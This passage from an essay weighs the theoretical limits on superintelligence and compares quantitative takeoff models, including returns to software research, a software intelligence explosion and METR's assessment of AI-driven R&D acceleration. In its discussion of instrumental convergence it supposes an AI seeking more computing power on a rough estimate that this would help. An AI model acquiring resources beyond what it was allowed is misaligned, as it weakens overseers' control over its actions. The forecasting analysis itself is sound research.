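Logic sets a similar limit on proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and can be listed by a program leaves some true statements unprovable. Genewein and colleagues connect this with the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such a machine cannot make an improvement unless it can prove the improvement's value. Developers of present systems mostly try a change and measure the result, which gives them less certainty but avoids this restriction.

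### Hard problems, and a limit that fell

Many problems have a method that always works but takes far too long. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The open question known as P versus NP is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. Most researchers believe that the answer is no.

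The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. With 100 variables, trying every setting takes about 10³⁰ steps, and an algorithm from 1985 reduces this to about 10²¹. Researchers later found faster algorithms, but for 27 years many of them assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT must take exponentially long in the worst case.

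In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a simplified version by Shiva Kintali. For any positive number ε, however small, there is an algorithm that solves a problem with n variables and m conditions in at most

C(n + m + 1)ᶜ · 2^(εn)

steps, where the constants C and c depend on ε. If ε is 0.01, the exponential factor for 100 variables is only 2. The constants may be enormous, however, so the theorem does not by itself provide a practical program, and nobody has yet found an algorithm for 3-SAT that is efficient in the strict sense.

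This refutation is a reason for caution when using complexity theory to bound superintelligence. The hypothesis was supported mainly by the failure of capable people to find faster algorithms. That failure reflects the abilities of human researchers, which a more capable mind might exceed. According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Much of modern encryption relies on the same kind of evidence. The refutation does not directly break any of this encryption, but Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects that some future algorithms will.

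A proved limit is safer. In November 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof about the permanent, a quantity that one computes from a square table of numbers by adding up certain products of its entries. The determinant has the same formula except that some of the products carry a minus sign, and it is easy to compute. The permanent is not, at least for methods that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the new bound for a table with n rows: the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

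2^(a(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant a, which is faster than any fixed power of n.

No future intelligence will be able to violate this theorem, but the lower bound it sets may be small at practical sizes. If a is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound for a table with a million rows is about n^2.7 steps, and just reading the table takes n². The number of steps actually required may be far higher, but nobody has proved that it is.

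Aaronson was astonished that AI could prove limits of this kind. One of the new proofs shows exactly how fast the amount of computation needed for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, must grow with the size of the input in the standard model. He now feels that a proof that P differs from NP is not far off. Seven weeks earlier, Fortnow (2026) had written in *Open No More* that none of the results OpenAI had just released brought an answer to the P versus NP question any closer. Even if Aaronson is right, the proof would concern the hardest cases of each problem, and the cases that people need to solve are often much easier.

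### The most that evidence can teach

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, gives an upper bound on learning. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and rewards, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight: each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its weight. Each observation shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No other agent scores higher on the formal measure that Genewein and colleagues use for their scale of intelligence, and no other method of prediction makes fewer mistakes on average.

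A simple case shows why such a learner needs so little data. Suppose that a 20-bit program determines a series of yes-or-no results, and that every rival hypothesis also makes definite predictions. The learner always predicts the answer whose hypotheses have more total weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ and never loses any, so the learner can make at most 20 mistakes.

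There is also a minimum amount of evidence needed to find an answer. If exactly one of a million equally likely compounds works, no mind can be sure of identifying it from fewer than 20 yes-or-no results, because 19 results can distinguish only 524,288 cases. But how many compounds seem equally likely depends on what the researcher already understands. Someone with a good theory of the disease might start with ten candidates and need only four results. The bound applies to the evidence still needed after using all existing knowledge, and outsiders can't easily tell how much a superintelligence would learn from the existing literature.

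AIXI cannot be computed. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach it as computing power increases, but the straightforward ones need resources that grow too quickly to be practical. They also point out that a specialised system can beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. The theory therefore establishes that a ceiling exists, but not how far below it people or present models are.

### Chaos and the range of a forecast

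In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose that each bounce off a round bumper in a pinball machine multiplies any error in the ball's predicted position by five, and that a forecast is useless once the error reaches a centimetre. Someone who measures the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Measuring it to the width of an atom, a million times more precisely, adds only eight or nine more. Every further bounce requires five times the precision, and below the atomic scale quantum uncertainty limits the precision available.

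The weather behaves similarly. If errors double every two days, extending a forecast by ten days requires initial measurements 32 times as accurate, which more computing power cannot supply. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and that similar problems may affect predictions about societies.

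The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes, concludes that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because good decisions depend on good predictions. This seems right for a single decision whose effects unfold over years with no chance of correction. The limit matters much less when an agent can keep adjusting. A pinball player only needs to predict where the ball will next reach the flippers, not its path through twelve bounces. An agent can also choose to work with predictable things, as engineers do when they build bridges whose behavior they can predict.

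### Whether experts are already near the limit

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in some tasks the remaining error comes mostly from chance, and that people are already close to the best achievable performance. Their examples are forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, especially people working in teams.

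Some evidence about forecasting supports them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in a passage that Sotala quotes, inferred that the task is impossible. They observed that the twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and asked whether anyone could know how it would have differed.

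But experts may also do badly because they get too little feedback. Weather forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never do, so analysts have little chance to improve even if their subject is predictable. A later tournament run by Tetlock's team suggests that feedback matters. The team scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always answering fifty-fifty would earn 0.5. In the first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, and their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's at 100 days.

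These results show that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. They do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about trained people and teams. Someone who gave about 81 percent to the correct answer every time would score 0.07. A perfect score is 0, so no forecaster, however intelligent, could improve on that by more than 0.07 on the same questions. For questions about events decades ahead, we have no comparable record to show how much room for improvement remains.

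The limit can also move as methods improve. Before modern meteorology, weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork, so an observer might have concluded that the weather was unpredictable. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually hold about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can include thousands of variables. Sotala's evidence on persuasion is less direct. By 2015, software could judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends could. Knowing a person better might make an argument more persuasive, but it doesn't follow that any argument would get them to act against their own interests.

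### The part that does not speed up

Even a mind with excellent ideas may have to wait for results. Suppose that a research project takes ten years, and that AI speeds up 90 percent of the work 100-fold and the rest not at all. The new duration, as a fraction of the old, is

0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109,

so the project runs about nine times faster and takes a year and five weeks. If the 90 percent took no time at all, the project would still last a year. The overall gain can never exceed tenfold, however intelligent the AI is.

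This calculation is weak because it assumes that the remaining 10 percent stays fixed. In a project to treat Alzheimer's disease, that part might be a year of watching patients. The year would remain only if nobody could simulate the patients well enough to replace them, and nobody found an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably showed after a month whether the drug worked. The project would also have to need as many rounds of trials as before, even though better hypotheses should mean fewer failures, and be unable to run those rounds side by side. Regulators would have to keep requiring the same evidence. If better planning only halved the waiting time, the total time would fall to 0.059 of the original, making the project about 17 times faster.

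After the speed-up, waiting takes up 92 percent of the project's time, so almost all further effort will go into shortening the wait. The calculation also assumes that the AI does the same project as the people did, so it sets no limit on projects that people could never have finished.

Genewein and colleagues think that physical experiments and the manufacture of better chips would slow any loop in which AI improves AI. Sotala expects this to matter less in some fields than in others, because an AI could learn a great deal of mathematics, software security and even social behaviour from existing records, while physics would probably require new experiments. Genewein and colleagues also discuss other bottlenecks, including a shortage of good training data and the lack of a reliable way to grade work beyond human ability. They suggest possible ways round each, such as data from simulations,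 and regard the strength of every bottleneck as an open question.

### Why exact limits can be empty

Genewein and colleagues themselves make the most damaging objection to theoretical bounds, which is that they can be exactly true and practically irrelevant. Provably perfect chess would require searching a tree of possible games too vast for even very advanced computers, so a superintelligence will not achieve it. Yet an engine on an ordinary phone can already beat any person without playing perfectly.

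A famous route-planning problem illustrates the difference between finding a very good answer and proving that it is the best. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long on the researchers' map. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, the researchers had proved by June that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a possible saving of less than 0.01%. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the best took them until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine. A delivery company would have been satisfied with the route without that proof.

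Arguments against superintelligence sometimes overlook that an agent can act on rough estimates. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no physical computer could evaluate all the combinations of variables that matter in the real world, so no AI could have a complete formula for scoring outcomes. He concludes that the case for instrumental convergence fails. Yet in his own account of evolution, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness is a usable sign of poison, without computing its chances of survival. An AI could likewise seek more computing power based on a rough estimate that it would help.

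A forecaster can treat a complexity limit as a ceiling only if they know that no good approximation exists either. Genewein and colleagues argue that this often cannot be known in advance, and they illustrate the point with data compression. Every file has a shortest program that reproduces it exactly, and any shorter program can produce only an imperfect copy. The Kolmogorov structure function describes how good the best copy can be at each program length. For a photograph, the quality may decline gradually as the program shrinks. For a million digits of pi, a fairly short program gets every digit right, but one slightly shorter may do no better than guessing. No general method can determine which pattern a file will follow, because the only way to find out is to run the shorter programs, and some of them never stop.

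That result concerns methods that must work for every file. For particular problems, researchers can sometimes prove how good an efficient approximation can be. One example is dividing the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum. The unique games conjecture implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless P equals NP. Fortnow reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. Complexity theory can therefore supply the kind of bound that Genewein and colleagues say is missing. But this bound also concerns the worst case, and the same algorithm does much better than its guarantee on many actual networks.

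Sotala similarly concluded that limits to prediction set no meaningful upper bound on what AI could do in practice. An AI could not make a single plan that allowed for every possibility, but it could adapt to events faster than its opponents, as a strong player does in a game too complex to work out from the start. The limits on human brains include the width of the birth canal, the energy that neurons use and the speed of their signals, and it would be a strange coincidence if the level of intelligence these allow were also the highest useful level. Sotala also cites a long-running study of gifted young people, in which 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter of the top 1 percent in ability later earned patents, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest quarter. Those figures suggest that extra ability remains useful even near the top of the human range, though family and schooling may explain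 part of the difference, and the figures don't show how useful extra ability would be far beyond that range.

### Bounds that a forecaster can use

A bound is most useful when getting close to it is not enough to achieve the goal and no other method gives the same result. Even a message travelling at almost the speed of light takes minutes to reach Mars, which is too late to save a vehicle that needs a correction within seconds. Energy limits are useful once the power supply and type of machine are specified. A one-gigawatt data centre at room temperature cannot erase more than about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second, whatever software it runs, so a forecast that requires a higher rate of erasure is wrong unless it also assumes colder or reversible hardware.

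Limits on evidence and waiting time are closer to present practice, so they will probably affect more forecasts. If a regulator requires evidence that patients still have their memories five years after treatment, collecting it will take at least five years. Anyone who predicts a cure within two years of superintelligence must therefore explain what would replace the five-year trial. Researchers can already investigate whether a blood test or a simulation could replace it.

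## Mathematical models of a takeoff

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion holds only if machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Researchers have since expressed this condition as a number, r, which they try to estimate from the history of AI. Each round of improvement takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The models that use r take their mathematics from the economics of growth, and older uses of the same mathematics show how such models fail.

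### Three curves that begin alike

An exponential quantity grows at a constant percentage rate. If N is its size and a is the rate, then

dN/dt = aN.

A sigmoid starts in nearly the same way but slows as it approaches a ceiling, K:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K).

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with size. The simplest case is

dN/dt = aN²,

and its solution is N = N₀/(1 − aN₀t), where N₀ is the starting size. The denominator shrinks to zero when t = 1/(aN₀), so N becomes infinite at a finite date.

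Suppose three quantities start at 100 and initially grow 10 percent a year, and the sigmoid has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Sigmoid | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 122 | 122 | 125 |
| 5 | 162 | 165 | 200 |
| 9 | 232 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 966 | 14,841 | no value |

After two years the three figures lie within 3 percent of one another, so measurements that are off by a few percent could not show which curve growth is following. The hyperbola diverges first. It doubles in five years, then in two and a half, then in one and a quarter, and so doubles infinitely many times within the first ten years. The sigmoid and the exponential are still close in year 9, although the sigmoid will level off at 1,000 and the exponential will pass 14,000.

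Data on AI leave the same kind of doubt. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and another two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve affects forecasts because two straight lines suggest that a new technique raised the pace once, while a steady upward bend could be the start of a hyperbola.

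### A formula that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population, which ran from the time of Christ to 1958. If t is the year, their formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, and the predicted population becomes infinite. The exact day was a joke, since the fit left an uncertainty of five or six years either way. The serious reasoning behind the model was that people who can communicate join forces against hunger and other dangers, so a larger population might grow faster per head than a smaller one.

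The curve fitted two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent. Von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the doomsday date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, and it remained accurate for decades after publication. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date, the real population was slightly above the prediction. For 2020, however, the formula gives 26.6 billion, while the real population was about 7.8 billion.

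*End of the world in 2026?*, an article with an interactive version of the formula, dates the formula's failure to around 2000 and attributes it to the lack of any limit on resources. Falling birth rates are a better explanation. According to the fact-checking network SEE Check (2024), population growth has slowed since the 1960s mainly because people have had fewer children. The formula assumed that the gains from cooperation would go toward increasing the population, which stopped being true before any general food shortage could halt growth.

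For decades, the total population did not reveal that the model was failing. In 1994 the population still fit the curve, but anyone who compared growth rates would have seen that the formula implied growth of 3 percent a year, while the real rate was about half that and falling.

Even past population growth fits a hyperbola less well than it seemed to in 1960. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, used data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was at first exponential and extremely slow, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic phase gives an infinite population in 2030.

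If a growth formula reaches infinity on a certain date, it must stop working by then. Von Foerster's readers could correctly infer from his equation that something would change before 2027, but not that families would become smaller or what would happen after that date. Genewein and colleagues make the corresponding point about AI. Ray Solomonoff discussed hyperbolic growth through AI self-improvement as early as 1985, but in finite systems friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it would reach infinity. Nobody knows at what point friction would begin to slow AI that automates AI research.

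### When AI does the research

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a company whose AI has taken over all of its AI research. They hold the company's stock of chips constant, so progress can come only from software, which includes algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can produce research worth as much as that of twice as many copies of the original AI.

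The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

1. To double software once, the company must multiply its total effort to date by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.
2. The workforce is also twice as large as it was during the previous doubling, because the workforce is made of software.
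3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the last, but a doubled workforce finishes it in 0.89 of the time. The doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the formula reaches infinity after about 9.2 times the length of the first doubling. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much effort as the last and takes 1.19 times as long. Software still improves without limit, but the tenth doubling after the first takes 5.7 times as long as the first did.

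This version assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research, which is too generous. People working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts, and they need computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for both with the equation

dS/dt = a(L^α · C^(1−α))^λ · S^(1−β).

Here S is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing power for experiments and a is a constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to computing power, λ falls below 1 when parallel work is wasteful, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If C is fixed and L is proportional to S, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β). This rate rises as software improves only if λα is greater than β. In this notation r is λα/β, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

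The factor between successive doubling times becomes 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα. Davidson and Houlden's middle values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, so p is 0.3, which makes the timelines for r = 1.2 and r = 0.8 much more similar. With r at 1.2, the time to reach infinity in the formula is now 29 times the first doubling time. With r at 0.8, the tenth further doubling takes only 1.7 times as long as the first. A thousandfold improvement in software, about ten doublings, takes 8.6 times the first doubling time when r is 1.2 and 12.8 times when r is 0.8. Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether doublings keep getting faster or slower, but it has much less effect on how long the first thousandfold improvement takes.

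Davidson and Houlden also give software a ceiling, because no program could make a pocket calculator perform like an expert. In their model, r falls by an equal step with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, so nothing becomes infinite. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. With the middle value of p, progress at that point is less than 20 percent faster than at the start. In the typical case, the loop itself therefore adds little speed, and most of the acceleration comes when AI first replaces the human researchers.

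### The jump at the start

Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace each researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labour. In their equation, this makes software progress only about 15 times as fast, because the extra copies multiply its speed by 30^0.3, or about 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5.

Other methods gave broadly similar figures. When five AI researchers were asked directly how much such a system would speed up AI progress, their answers implied a tenfold gain for software. Their estimates of the separate sources of speed-up implied a 28-fold gain. Davidson and Houlden chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8 because, they argue, weaker AI would already have found many of the easy gains. They assume software has recently been doubling every three months, so at the median speed-up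 the first doubling would take about 11 days. If r stayed constant, a thousandfold improvement would take about 14 weeks at r = 1.2 and 21 weeks at r = 0.8.

Across the full range of their assumptions, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from additional chips. They think compressing thirty years into one would require a new kind of AI.

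In its 2025 takeoff forecast, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relied less on r and more on estimates of how long people without AI help would need to reach each stage, combined with estimates of how much AI would speed up the work. It estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up the work 5-fold and a superhuman AI researcher 417-fold. In the median forecast, a superintelligent AI researcher arrives eight months after the superhuman coder, and superintelligence in every cognitive field follows five months later. By Davidson and Houlden's very rough calculation, their own model gives a 20 percent chance of a faster takeoff. A weakness of both methods is that they depend on judgements about systems that nobody has observed.

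Neither method predicts what a superintelligence could do. Davidson and Houlden's model tracks effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. To translate this into ability, they use a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about the effect of a millionfold increase, equal to six years of recent progress. On that guess, a company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each at the level of a top expert, would end with 30 million that think four times as fast. Each would also exceed a top expert by about three times as much as a top expert exceeds a median one. The estimates of number and speed measure how much more work the system could do. Only the third estimate concerns the kind of ability that Vinge thought people could not foresee, and it is the least certain.

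### Estimates of r

Most estimates start from how fast software has improved. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collected figures for how long it takes to halve the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Epoch AI estimated about 8 months for language models, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. OpenAI found 25 days, over a short period, for systems that play the video game Dota. Algorithms in general have improved more slowly. A survey of many families of algorithm found that nearly half had barely improved on very large problems over several decades.

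Estimating r from these figures requires comparing them with the growth in research effort. The best such comparison comes from image recognition, where Epoch found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden adjust this figure for the ways an AI-run company would differ.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
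| Efficiency gains also make it possible to train more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer collect easy gains by moving to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its ceiling | 1.2 |

Every step is defensible, but several are large enough to change the answer. Without the allowance for improvements after training, the final estimate of r would be about 0.8. The cut from 3 to 1.7 reflects the difference between two estimates of progress on the same task, with doubling times of 9 and 16 months. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 and treat equal ratios within it as equally likely, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This gives a 58 percent chance that r exceeds 1, which is the basis for their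 "probably".

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI made separate estimates of r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models, but the range of estimates also included values below 1. Counting a field's papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Language models, for instance, depend on residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on vision.

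Their other estimate uses OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, which makes r

1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate is as close to the threshold as could reasonably be expected. It excludes academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so the true value may be higher.

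Ho and Whitfill then consider what happens when AI supplies unlimited labour but the supply of chips stays the same. If labour has a weight of only one-third, r falls to a third of its value, and all their estimates drop below 1. Davidson and Houlden also reduce r to account for a fixed supply of chips, but only by a quarter. They argue that the most useful experiments are about as large as the training of a leading model, and that the number of these companies can run has never grown much, because leading models grew along with the supply of chips. Past progress therefore owed less to additional experiments than it seems. Using Ho and Whitfill's larger cut would lower Davidson and Houlden's final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5.

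Present estimates therefore do not show whether the feedback loop would speed up or fade. More data of the same sort would not help much, since no company has multiplied its research labour by 900 while keeping its number of chips constant. If labour and experiments cannot replace each other at all, long-run progress depends on the supply of chips, whatever the value of r in past data.

### Whether harder research stops the loop

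The philosopher David Thorstad is the best-known critic of the assumption that growth through self-improvement would last. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, and the usual example is the computer chip. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping chips improving at their usual pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

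The growing difficulty of research in that example does not show that a feedback loop would fade. An 18-fold rise in research effort over four decades is roughly one doubling per decade, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about five times per decade, so r, as defined above, was about 5 for chips. The parameter already includes the growing difficulty of research, so it can be well above 1 even in a field where every advance takes more work than the last. Chip progress did not become explosive because the researchers were people, whose numbers do not double when a chip gets better.

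The objection is stronger when it concerns the future value of r. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that in most fields returns fall faster than they have in software, and returns in software may fall as fast once researchers have found the easier improvements. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain. Davidson and Houlden expect at least several, and estimate that software is 6 to 16 tenfold gains from its limit. They start from the human brain, which learns what an expert knows using about 10²⁴ operations, and assume that the first AI able to replace researchers will need 10²⁸. AI would then have to become 10,000 times more efficient to learn as efficiently as people do. The brain is good evidence that such learning is possible, but not that AI researchers would quickly discover how to achieve it. Davidson and Houlden say that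 their estimate of gains beyond the brain's efficiency is largely guesswork.

Another obstacle is that training a leading model can take months, which seems to rule out a doubling every 11 days. Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's paper, replies that more efficient algorithms also shorten training, so a company could use part of each gain to train faster. When Davidson and Houlden add this to their model, the broad result still holds. The reply is weaker for steps that must happen in sequence. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation lets an infinite number of researchers make infinite progress at once, although no number of them could do so in five minutes, because experiments take time to run. The growth models mostly leave out this delay, which is another form of the fixed waiting time described in the previous section.

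### Whether the loop has begun

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. It measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

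METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put AI's share at about 80 percent, with high uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

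Some of the doubling may be an effect of measurement. METR itself gave two reasons, according to Infobae: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The shape of the curve also depends on which models it includes. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably read the data as a single jump at the Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. That reading fails once the unreleased models are added, which is a strong reason to take the acceleration seriously, though this evidence comes from only a handful of models from one company.

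Anthropic's staff thought the effect on their own work was far larger. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, they would not contradict a doubling overall. If labour has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill give it, work done 12 times as fast makes research 12^(1/3), or about 2.3, times as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's weight of one-half, research would be about 3.5 times as fast.

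Output figures are just as hard to interpret. In a July note, METR (2026) examined an eightfold increase in the amount of code produced. If extra code was of little use to researchers, the increase could mean that AI had made coding at least 23 times as fast and that they spent most of the time saved on other work. A much smaller gain in coding speed would produce the same increase if extra code was very valuable.

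Progress on well-specified tasks may also overstate how much AI can do in real research. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares benchmark results with data on the work that OpenAI and Google give to AI internally. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. This gap does not rule out a feedback loop. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, and it can be useful for that even if it handles only short tasks.

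Spending is the main rival explanation for the faster pace at Anthropic. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis does not determine how much AI itself contributed. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and that much of its visible acceleration was catching up. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the question, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Some of that money presumably pays for AI to do research, which makes it both an input and part of the feedback loop.

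A doubling of pace is not enough to determine r. It resembles the jump at the start of Davidson and Houlden's model, while r describes whether the pace keeps rising afterwards on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's stock was growing. The research also still depends on people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

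Ho and Whitfill think researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of past data. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to its researchers and see how much the smaller budgets slow the discovery of better algorithms. This would directly measure the weight that separates a final r of 1.2 from one of 0.5. The company could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of chips matters less. Testing this at the scale of a leading model takes as much computing power as training one, so only a few companies could do it.

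## Extending measured trends in AI capability

A forecaster can avoid estimating r by plotting some measure of AI progress against time and extending the line. The data already include the effect of whatever AI contributes to AI research. But because the method doesn't include a theory of why the points lie on a line, it can't predict when the trend will end.

### Compute, scores and hours

Effective compute measures what goes into AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these make

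1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year. The figure for algorithms could be too low, since a more recent estimate puts it at six. That would raise the total to 22.5. After three years, tenfold growth gives a factor of 1,000 and 22.5-fold growth a factor of about 11,400.

This trend is good for predicting how cheap today's abilities will become. Even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of a given task at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. The trend is much less useful for predicting new abilities, because each further advance may take exponentially more computing.

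The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures results using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the candidates are AI models and the tests are benchmarks. Models that have taken both an easy benchmark and a harder one link the two, so the scale can continue after the best models get everything right on the easy one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out the drawback that the index has no unit anyone can interpret. Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

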